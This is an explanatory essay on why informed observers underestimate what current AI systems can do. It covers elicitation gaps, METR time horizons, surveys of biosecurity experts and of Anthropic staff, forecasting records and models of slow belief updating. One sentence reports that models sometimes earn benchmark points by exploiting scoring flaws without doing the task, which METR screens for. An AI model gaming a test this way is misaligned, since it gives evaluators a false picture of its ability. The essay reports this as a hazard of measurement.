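# Why informed observers underestimate capabilities that AI systems already have

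## What it means to underestimate an ability AI already has

People underestimate the present abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) when they believe that no AI system can do a task that at least one already can. These systems are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text, write text and code on request, and can operate other software once a developer connects them to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make several of the best-known models, and new versions come out every few months.

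*Frontier models* are the most capable models in existence at a given date. Companies keep some of them private for a while, so outsiders can know only the *public frontier models*, the best of those already released. The public frontier is the fair standard for most claims about AI, because a doctor or a civil servant can't fairly be blamed for misjudging a model that nobody outside its maker has seen.

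### Capability, default behaviour, reliability and use

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model of that name, includes a demonstration in which the model fills in an American income tax return. Although the company chose the example, it is still evidence of *capability*, meaning what an AI system can do under some feasible setup, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. It is much weaker evidence of *default behaviour*, meaning what happens when a taxpayer opens a free chatbot, perhaps one with a smaller model and no browser access, and types a one-line request. One correct return also doesn't establish the model's *reliability*, meaning how often it would get a hundred different returns right. *Use*, the number of people who hand their taxes to a model, depends on price, law, habit and trust as well as on capability.

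An AI model can be capable of much more than its result in any one setup shows. ARC-AGI-3 is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models; its tasks are abstract puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra with its standard software at maximum reasoning effort and recorded 62.7%. The same model scored 99.9% with different connecting software, which the foundation calls a Provider Adapter (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026). Someone who knew only the lower score would have a fair idea of what the model does in the standard setup but would underestimate what it can do. OpenAI put the higher score in its announcement, and readers who saw only that might expect too much of the model in other setups.

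Reliability is also easy to misread from an average success rate. The testing nonprofit METR posts its measurements on a page titled *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which includes results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So "it works about half the time" can describe a model that dependably does some jobs and never does others, and a user who happens to try one of the jobs it can't do will see only failure.

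High benchmark scores do not guarantee dependable work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although they included the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's own capability index.

### Errors about the present and errors about the future

*Present-capability error* is the difference between what an observer believes AI can do today and what it can actually do. An accountant who tells a client in December 2026 that no AI system can fill in a tax return makes this error. A colleague who said in 2022 that no system would manage it before 2035 wrongly forecast the pace of change, but may have known exactly what the systems of 2022 could do.

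Published evidence often conflates underestimating current abilities with underestimating future progress, sometimes in a title. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast from January 14 of that year. At the time, the model with the best measured result was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer about five hours. Cotra's median guess for the best model at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February, and by early March Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's understanding of existing capabilities in January was as good as anyone's, and the error was in the extrapolation.

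The two errors contribute to each other. A forecaster who gets the rate of progress right but starts from last year's systems will still predict milestones a year late. But a bad forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster's view of current systems was out of date. If experts say that a milestone is five years off and a model reaches it in one, they may still have known what AI could do when they answered.

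### Who the informed observers are

Informed observers have some reason to know about AI, but they learn about it in different ways. AI researchers have test scores and their own daily use, though someone who works on one narrow problem may see little of what models do elsewhere. Experts in other fields, such as doctors or lawyers, try a system on questions from their own work and read studies in their own journals. Officials seldom test systems themselves. They read documents such as the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, draws on two years of testing. Journalists use company announcements, published results and interviews, while regular users rely on their recent experience with a particular product. All of these groups also look at visible effects, such as whether firms hire fewer people or software has got noticeably better.

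All of this is reasonable evidence, but it covers only part of the field. Even METR, a specialist in testing AI models, tells readers not to treat its figures as a complete record of the most capable models, because it lacks the staff to test every release.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

To say that an observer is wrong about the present, one needs an accepted fact about the present, and such facts are harder to establish than they look. Take a single task and a single model. Let $p(s)$ be the model's chance of success under setup $s$, where the setup includes the prompts, tools, settings, computing budget and any further training. The model's capability on that task is the highest value that $p(s)$ reaches over all feasible setups:

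$$C = \max_{s} \, p(s)$$

A tester tries only one or a few setups, so the result, luck and cheating aside, can be at most $C$ and may be lower. *Elicitation* means choosing and improving the setup to bring out what a model can do, and the *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's score in a given test and what it could achieve with better elicitation. One large part of the setup is the *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. Nobody can try every setup, so AISI acknowledges that its results may generally underestimate the ceiling of capabilities.

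One genuine success with any feasible setup is enough to show that an ability exists, so a failure with one setup does not rule it out. A setup in which a human expert supplies the hard step does not count. A model can also earn points without doing the task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so METR has both software and human reviewers look for such cases before it publishes. Some successes are flukes, which is one reason to run each task several times. However, if competent people with every incentive to succeed try many setups over months and get nowhere, the ability is probably absent.

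Whether AI can do a task also depends on how often it must succeed. Someone searching a program for a security flaw may be content with one success in twenty attempts, provided a success is easy to confirm, but a payroll department would not be. The question "can AI do this?" has no definite answer until someone specifies a success rate, a date and a fairly exact description of the task, and surveys and newspaper columns often specify none of them.

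Under this definition, we can show that an observer underestimated an AI system only when someone has demonstrated the ability in question. Without a demonstration, the claim that a system has a hidden ability can't be refuted, since some untried setup could always work. This also biases the evidence. A single demonstration refutes the claim that AI cannot do something, but people who claim that it can are nearly always able to blame a failure on the setup. Documented underestimates will therefore be easier to find than documented overestimates, whichever mistake people make more often.

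### The time horizon

A benchmark percentage gives little sense of how much a model can do. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares benchmark scores with temperature: one degree Celsius is the same amount of warmth anywhere on the scale, but one more point on a benchmark may be a small or a very large gain in capability.

METR's answer is to measure tasks in human working time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*: the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. For most tasks METR pays professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then puts a model in a scaffold and gives it six attempts at each task, within a time limit and a *token budget*, the amount of text the model may read and write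 before the test stops it. Last comes a logistic curve that predicts success from human time. If $t$ is the human time and $h$ the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter, by a factor of $4^{1/\beta}$.

People often misread this measure. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model is typically several times faster on those it completes. A model with this horizon also can't do everything a person can do in two hours. The tasks in the original suite come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. The human testers also started without background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or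 freelance contractor, not by someone who already knows the project.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), presents results for public models on a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In March 2025, METR had estimated a doubling time of about seven months. The increase from Opus 4.5's five hours to a forty-hour week is three doublings in about a year, which roughly fits the faster pace, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

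The figure of a week is rough, because the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Equal multiples of human time also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

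The models did worse on tasks in the new suite that call for judgment. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to calculate that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long as the real ones. Faisal gives the real horizons as about 16 and nine minutes. These figures reflect how reliably models did messy work in the setups that staff happened to use, so they don't set an upper limit on what the models can do. But they are a good reason not to picture "a working week" as an ordinary week at the office.

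### Capability overhang

Present-capability error concerns what people believe AI systems can do, while *capability overhang*, a term often used in the same discussions, is the gap between what the systems can do and what people use them for. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang in terms of the value that people, businesses and countries get from AI, and reports that the typical power user draws on seven times as much "thinking power" as the typical user. OpenAI sells the product, so it has an interest in describing light use as a shortfall. The term is still useful as long as readers don't take it as a measure of ignorance. A hospital that knows precisely what a model can do, but doesn't use it because of liability rules, is an example of overhang without any mistake about AI. A programmer who uses a model all day for small edits, without suspecting that it could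 do the whole job, is an example of overhang that does involve a mistake.

Informed people could underestimate present AI for five reasons. People try a system and keep their first impression of it after better systems have come out. Researchers publish careful studies of models that newer ones have already superseded. Testers stop a model too early or give it too little help. Observers see a model fail at one thing and conclude that it lacks some general ability. Finally, *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through firms and society, takes years, so onlookers can mistake slow adoption for a sign that the systems cannot do much.

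## What surveys show about experts' knowledge of current AI

The natural way to find out whether informed people underestimate present AI is to ask them what it can do and check their answers. Hardly any survey does this. Surveys usually ask *when* AI will manage some task, and a date that turns out far too late may be just a bad forecast. The survey result that looks most like proof of expert ignorance comes from a question about dates.

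### The biorisk study

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute polled 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments), on whether language models might help someone start an epidemic. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* lists faculty from top molecular biology laboratories and researchers from biosecurity think tanks among the experts. Nearly four in five of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory work, so they were well placed to judge what a virologist can do. Some had also attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, but experts in biology do not necessarily keep up with new models.

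The institute described thirteen results that models might one day achieve, and asked respondents when each would happen and how it would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. One result concerned the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 multiple-choice questions about experiments that have gone wrong. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) explains that 57 virologists helped to develop the test, that many questions came from problems in their own experiments, and that the writers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. The institute asked respondents to suppose that AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on this test.

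The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI reached that level. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The experts' median was 1.25% if a model enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. It is odd that this figure is lower, since helping untrained people make a virus sounds much more dangerous than doing well on a written test. Perhaps the experts took a high test score as a sign of much broader ability. With 46 people and such small probabilities, the difference may also be noise, and the 1.5% is best read as "several times higher" than 0.3%. The median for the influenza case fell to 0.4% when the experts assumed that AI companies protect their models against *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) and that the law makes sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen customers and orders.

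The jump from 0.3% to 1.5% made it urgent to know how close AI was to matching a team of virologists, but nobody had yet measured how well such a team would do. According to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers compared AI with teams only after they had seen the risk estimates. They worked with SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, and used five teams. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, matched the best team. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030.

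### How much of that error concerned the present

The Forecasting Research Institute reports the result under the heading "Experts are underestimating current LLM capabilities" (LLM stands for large language model), but the same page dates some of the achievements to the months after the polling. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a forum post that introduces the study, says that experts underestimate AI "progress". The difference matters because "current" fairly described o3 when the institute published, but the respondents had answered before its release and nobody had asked them about it.

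Respondents could have known about the previous set of models. AI Frontiers reports that, on questions matched to each virologist's own specialty, GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro better than 67%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than 75% and OpenAI's o1 better than 89%. All four models were public by the middle of December 2024. The later o3 did better than 95%. So a respondent who believed in January 2025 that no AI could troubleshoot virology experiments on paper as well as a typical virologist was wrong. But the institute asked about the best team, and its evidence that AI had reached that level is the result for o3. A respondent who believed that no public model had yet matched the best team may well have been right.

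The ability may already have existed in an unreleased model while some respondents were answering the survey. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, in the middle of the polling, and in February 2025 it began to sell a research tool built on a version of the model. However, the version OpenAI showed in December was not the one it released in April, and it may not have been as good at virology. Even if it was, it would be unfair to call a biologist uninformed for not knowing an unreleased model's virology score.

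Respondents may also have overestimated the best human team. To predict when a model would match that team, they had to guess its score, because there was no result to look up. The VCT is hard even for specialists. A virologist who expected a good team to answer nearly every question correctly would have predicted a late date, even with perfect knowledge of what o1 could do.

A little arithmetic shows how much the survey leaves open. Let $G$ be the distance between the best public model and the best team at the time of the polling, and $v$ the speed at which models were closing it. Write $\hat{G}$ and $\hat{v}$ for what a respondent believed about each. If progress is steady, the wait is distance divided by speed, so

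$$\frac{\text{expected wait}}{\text{actual wait}} = \frac{\hat{G}}{G} \times \frac{v}{\hat{v}}$$

The median respondent expected a wait of about five years or more, but the actual wait was at most about four and a half months, from the start of December to the middle of April. The left side of the equation is therefore at least 13. Any split of this between the two factors on the right would fit the survey answers equally well. Someone who judged the distance correctly must have thought that models were improving at less than a thirteenth of their real speed. Someone who judged the speed correctly must have thought the distance was at least 13 times its real size, whether by underrating the model or by overrating the team. The exact multiples shouldn't be taken too seriously, because ability has no natural unit.

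Measured in calendar time, then, almost all of the error was in forecasting future progress. A respondent who said "2031" was wrong by about six years, and at most a few months of that could come from not noticing that it had already happened. Many of these experts probably also had a poor picture of the models of the day. If a biologist knew that o1 outscored about nine in ten specialists, it would be strange to guess that AI needed five more years to match a team, though not absurd, since a team can pool what its members know.

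Other tests show similar results. AI Frontiers notes that o1 scored around 87% on the WMDP, a test of the theoretical knowledge needed for weapons of mass destruction, compared with 60% for human experts. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* observes that models were below expert level on most published multiple-choice tests of this kind in early 2023 and have since clearly passed it. Anyone whose idea of AI in biology dated from early 2023 would have been badly out of date by the winter of 2024–25, at least about test performance.

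The last qualification matters because Epoch AI's staff thought that many WMDP questions looked more like a science quiz than real work. The VCT is much closer to laboratory work, but it is still a written test, and Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call it an open question how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk in *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's account of its year. Some experts may have had practical competence in mind when they gave a date for a test score. When the Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters what share of novices would complete three core laboratory tasks with a model's help, they overestimated instead. The median forecast was 27% and the result was 5%, according to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

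The institute could have settled most of this by asking each respondent in January 2025 to estimate what share of virologists the best public model would beat, then comparing the estimates with the 89% figure. The study is strong evidence that biology experts and superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and weaker, indirect evidence that they underrated the models they already had.

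### Anthropic's staff and the American public

A much larger survey asked directly about what AI can do now. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026. Employees of a leading AI company use the newest models every day, so comparing the two groups should reveal whether ordinary people are far behind in knowing what AI can do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, the two groups had essentially the same view of AI's current abilities.

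The questions on present ability are better worded than those in most surveys. Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean, explains that respondents saw eight tasks, from everyday email to a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and said when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional. The question concerned only what is technically possible, whether or not any company would use AI for the job. This comes close to asking about capability and keeps slow adoption out of the answers. The wording is less exact about reliability. "As well as a skilled professional" could mean at its best or every time, so two people with identical beliefs about AI might answer differently.

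The two samples also differ in ways that probably make the public look a little better informed than it is. The adults could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The researchers excluded these answers from each question's results. Employees had no such option, although they could skip a question. If a share $d$ of the public answers "don't know", a reported share $s$ corresponds to only $s(1-d)$ of all adults, so a reported 39% would mean somewhere between 31% and 34%. People who don't know what AI can do aren't exactly underestimating it, but they aren't well informed about it. The adults also came from an opt-in online panel, which leaves out people who don't use the internet, and Sacher and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the sample by age, income and other characteristics may not correct for this.

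More important, the two groups can agree and both be wrong. If AI can already do one of the eight tasks and 60% of each group says so, the groups agree perfectly, but 40% of each is wrong. Errors can also cancel out in the averages if some people overestimate AI and others underestimate it. Finding out who was right would require, for each task, either a demonstration that AI can do it or a serious but failed attempt to show that it can. That would be easy to provide for email, but people would argue about what counts for the harder tasks. Without such tests, the survey is good evidence against the idea that insiders know of current capabilities that the public has missed, but it cannot rule out that both groups underestimate what AI can do, or that both overestimate it.

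It also matters which tasks are on the list. Nearly everyone will agree that AI can write an email, so that answer reveals little about how much a respondent knows. Informed and uninformed people differ on the tasks that AI has only recently learned to do, and a list of eight that ranges from email to a Nobel Prize can include only a few of those.

The groups disagreed widely about how fast AI will advance. Among employees, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. When the polling firm Morning Consult asked the public again in September, the figure had risen to 44%, the largest change on any question. Park also reports that adults with jobs expected AI to be able to handle an average of 28% of their own working time by 2030, while the employees expected 75%. These results don't show which group will turn out to be right.

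Among American adults who use AI at work, 26% told Sacher and colleagues that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's employees. This difference concerns current AI, and it is the result that fits least well with agreement about the present. Two people can agree that AI can write a program but disagree widely about how much of the programmer's work that removes, and a yes-or-no question about ability won't reveal their disagreement.

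The comparison doesn't establish that many users underrate what the tools could do for them, though they may, because the two groups differ in their work and their access to AI. IT之家 mentions that Anthropic's employees have bigger AI budgets and often try unreleased models, while more of the public works in manual and service jobs. A shop manager who saves a third of the time on a weekly schedule and an engineer who saves 80% on a piece of software could both be describing their own work correctly. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of the researchers, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI. Such a difference could contribute to the disagreement about 2030, since someone who has watched a day's work shrink to two hours will find it easier to imagine the rest of the job going the same way. The researchers lean towards explaining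 the disagreement by the groups' different experience of AI. They found that people in both groups who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and to a similar degree, so the groups do not seem to have different theories of the labour market.

Anthropic sells AI, and its employees have reasons to think well of it. Their enthusiasm should have led them to a different view of current AI, so the agreement between the two groups is more interesting.

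### The record of forecasts

Most other surveys of experts contain only forecasts, which are at best indirect evidence of whether experts misjudge current capabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these surveys. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents forecast when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. Their combined forecast gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do tasks including building a payment website from scratch and composing a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new release.

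The survey's definition of "feasible" is unusually generous. A task counted if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, if it chose to. A task could therefore be feasible in October 2023 even if no existing system did it, so respondents who gave a late date were partly judging what laboratories at the time could have built. AI could already do at least one task on the list when the researchers answered. GPT-4 had been able to write readable Python code for simple sorting algorithms since its release in March 2023.

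These forecasts can't show whether AI researchers had noticed what GPT-4 could do, because of how Grace and colleagues combined the answers. They turned each person's answers into a probability curve that starts at the date of the survey, and then averaged the curves. The combined forecast always reaches 50% probability in the future, even if most respondents think the task is already feasible and write down the smallest number they can. To find out whether people have noticed something, a survey has to let them answer "this has already happened".

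The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a cleaner test of forecasts, since enough time has passed to score some of them. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute reviewed four questions about AI. Three were about the best score by mid-2025 on a benchmark: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was whether AI would by then have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

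| What happened by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a 9.7% probability, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress than there was, but the people who knew the subject did better than those who were good at forecasting in general. The four results are not independent. They all depend on how quickly language models improved in the same three years, so one wrong belief about that would produce all four misses. The results also don't show that anyone misjudged the AI of 2022, whose best scores were public at the time.

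Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on several benchmarks a year later, and he scored the forecasts in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters expected a best score of about 13% on MATH, but the actual best was 50%. On a benchmark for how well image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures, progress was slightly slower than they expected. The same people made both forecasts, using the same method over the same period. A general habit of underestimating AI would explain their larger error, on MATH, but not the smaller one.

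### Legislators and officials

No survey of what policymakers know about current AI is good enough to support a conclusion. Pollsters have asked officials for their opinions instead. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, for instance, surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and 2023 about the effects they expected from AI and the policies they would support. Support for regulation doesn't show whether an official knows what current models can do, because someone may favour strict rules because they overestimate today's systems, or oppose them with an accurate understanding.

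The remaining evidence is anecdotal, and not all of it suggests ignorance. Mueller and Donoughe report that speakers referred to the VCT throughout a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on AI and biology, and that SecureBio briefed senior decision-makers on national security. At least some members of Congress have therefore heard about one of the more alarming results. But members of a committee that holds a hearing on AI and biology are not typical legislators, and they may have heard about the test without knowing how the newest models perform on it.

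A survey to fill this gap would not be hard to design. It would describe about a dozen tasks precisely, set a success rate for each, and ask whether any public AI system can reach that rate today. Some would be tasks that AI has demonstrably done in the past few months. Others would have to be tasks that competent people have tried hard to get AI to do, without success, because otherwise a respondent who said yes to everything would get a perfect score. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same people new questions over time, and could easily add a few questions of this kind. Legislators would be harder to survey, mainly because few of them would want to take a test.

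## Impressions formed on older and weaker systems

A belief about AI can be right when a person forms it and wrong a year later because the systems have improved. Suppose that in June 2025 a lawyer asks a chatbot to compare two long contracts, sees it miss an important clause, and concludes that AI can't do this work. That may be a fair judgment of that system, but the lawyer then has little reason to try again. The test takes an hour, the lawyer thinks it will probably fail again, and the product looks the same because its maker keeps the name and interface when it replaces the model. By December 2026 the maker has replaced the model several times, but the lawyer's advice to colleagues is still based on the one from June 2025.

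People who liked an AI system when they first tried it keep using it, so they notice when it improves. Outdated impressions are therefore probably most common among people with a low opinion of AI. A survey to confirm this would have to ask people which model they last tried and when.

### How far an old impression falls behind

The size of the error depends on the age of the impression and on how fast the systems improve. Take the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, and suppose that it doubles every $d$ months. If the best model's horizon is $H$ today, it was $H \cdot 2^{-L/d}$ when the person last looked, $L$ months ago. Someone who still believes the old figure is too low by a factor of

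$$\frac{H}{H \cdot 2^{-L/d}} = 2^{L/d}$$

When the length of tasks AI can do doubles every six months, a three-month-old impression is too low by a factor of about 1.4, which hardly matters. After twelve months the factor is 4, and after eighteen it is 8. Someone who learned eighteen months ago that AI could do one-hour tasks would not know that it can now do tasks that fill a working day.

The factor rises steeply if the doubling time is shorter. METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months in March 2025, while Faisal's account of the newest models gives 3.6 months.

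| Age of the impression | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 4 | 10 |
| 18 months | 5.9 | 8 | 32 |

Progress on METR's tasks had sped up by the middle of 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for the length of tasks AI could complete at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At those speeds, a year-old impression is too low by factors of 3.3, 3.9 and 6.5 respectively, so someone who checks on AI once a year falls further behind each time.

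The factor compares the lengths of tasks at a fixed success rate, so it doesn't measure reliability directly. METR's logistic curve can be used to convert it into a change in success rate. Suppose the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which makes $\beta$, the steepness of the curve, about 0.86. If the 50% horizon then grows eightfold, the new model completes about 86% of the time a task that the old model completed half the time. A lawyer who went back to the contracts would still have about one chance in seven of seeing a failure, and might conclude that nothing had changed.

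A time horizon eight times as long also does not make a model eight times as useful, especially not to someone whose work consists of ten-minute tasks. The doubling time is based mostly on software tasks. If another ability doubles every two years, a year-old impression of it is too low by a factor of only 1.4.

### Why people update slowly

*Sticky Information Versus Sticky Prices* (Mankiw and Reis, 2002) models a similar delay in how firms set prices, to explain why inflation responds so slowly to a change in monetary policy. It proposes that keeping informed is costly, and that in each period only a fixed share $s$ of firms gets up-to-date information and works out new prices. The rest continue with old plans. Every firm has the same chance of updating, however long ago it last did so, and the average wait between updates is $1/s$ periods. Mankiw and Reis set $s$ at 0.25 per quarter, so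 a firm updates once a year on average. If firms can update at any moment instead of once a quarter, $1/s$ is also the average age of the information they hold.

The same model roughly describes a population that checks on AI once a year on average. The share of people whose information is $j$ quarters old is $s(1-s)^j$. With $s = 0.25$, a quarter of people are up to date, but 32% have information at least a year old and 10% at least two years old. If task length doubles every six months and people keep their old beliefs, the 32% underestimate it by a factor of 4 or more and the 10% by a factor of 16 or more. The average belief is about half the true figure, so it understates how far off many people are. If disappointed people also check again less often than satisfied ones, as seems likely, the oldest beliefs will be even more out of date.

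However, a firm with year-old information in this model charges the price that it expected, a year ago, to be right for today, so it allows for every change that it could see coming. Mankiw and Reis simulated a fall in inflation that the central bank announces two years ahead, and found that the loss of output was only about a fifth as large as when the fall was a surprise. Similarly, someone who last tried AI a year ago, but knew that task length doubles every six months, could multiply the old figure by four and be about right without trying a newer model. Old information causes an error as large as $2^{L/d}$ only when people don't allow for what has changed since, and psychologists have found two habits that would stop people from allowing for it.

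*Conservatism*, which Ward Edwards described in the 1960s, is the tendency to revise beliefs in the right direction but not far enough when new evidence arrives. A typical experiment uses two bags of poker chips, one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, the other with the proportions reversed. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before the next draw. Eight are red and four are blue. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this is the mostly red bag are $(7/3)^4$, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. Most people estimate between 70% and 80%. Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to revise their beliefs as much as they should after one.

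The analogy with AI is imperfect. People in the experiment know exactly what is in the bags, but someone who reads about an impressive AI result can't be sure the story is accurate and can reasonably discount it. Also, one genuine demonstration settles whether AI can do a task at all, so conservatism better explains why people are slow to revise their beliefs about how *often* AI succeeds, which requires adding up many small pieces of evidence.

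The other habit is *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to project exponential growth as something closer to a straight line. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue a series of figures that grew exponentially, and most of the guesses were far too low. Suppose someone sees the time horizon go from one hour to two in six months and expects it to gain another hour every six months. Eighteen months later this person believes that AI can do five-hour tasks, but three more doublings have taken the horizon to sixteen hours. The guess is closer than an estimate that stayed at two hours, but it is still too low by a factor of about three.

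Anyone with old information about AI has to forecast its present capabilities, so a bias that distorts predictions about next year will also distort beliefs about today. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public were the most likely to underestimate it. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be too slow. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

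### A test for slow updating

One can detect slow updating without reading anyone's mind, because it leaves a pattern in published forecasts. If forecasters absorb news fully as it arrives, a revision reveals nothing about the error that remains. If they absorb it slowly, an upward revision is a sign that the forecast is still too low. The economists Coibion and Gorodnichenko turned this into a test, which compares the error in an average forecast with the latest revision to it. Let $x$ be the outcome and $F_t$ the average forecast at time $t$:

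$$x - F_t = b\,(F_t - F_{t-1}) + \text{noise}$$

Forecasters are efficient if $b$ is zero and under-react if it is positive. When a share $s$ of people updates each period, $b$ equals $(1-s)/s$. Mankiw and Reis' figure of 0.25 for $s$ makes $b$ equal to 3, so each revision to the average forecast leaves an error three times as large as the revision.

The test requires a known outcome, and most of the milestones in AI forecasts haven't happened yet. *Information Rigidities* (Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2014) uses an equivalent test that compares each revision with the one before it, since slow forecasters revise repeatedly in the same direction. In forecasts of economic growth for 36 countries, this pattern was clear in the averages but much weaker in individual forecasts, and individuals updated quite often. That fits better with people who regularly look at unclear evidence and revise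 cautiously than with people who go a year without looking. The economist Jeff Fuhrer found, in surveys of professional forecasters and consumers, that individuals also revise by less than new information warrants. If opinions about AI work in the same way, more frequent contact with new models will help but won't remove the whole error.

### Revisions of AI timelines

People who publish *timelines*, forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, follow the field more closely than almost anyone. Many of these forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but AGI usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) collects forecasts from people who had made at least two. Most moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024, and nearly all who revised in 2025 moved them further away. Everyone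 who revised between January and April 2026 moved the date closer again.

Slow updating alone does not easily explain the reversal. In August 2025 Greenblatt explained why the year had disappointed people with high expectations. There had been good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by then, but progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Many forecasters moved their predicted dates later, and AI then advanced faster than they expected. In the Coibion–Gorodnichenko test, a revision in one direction followed by an error in the other is a sign of *over*-reaction.

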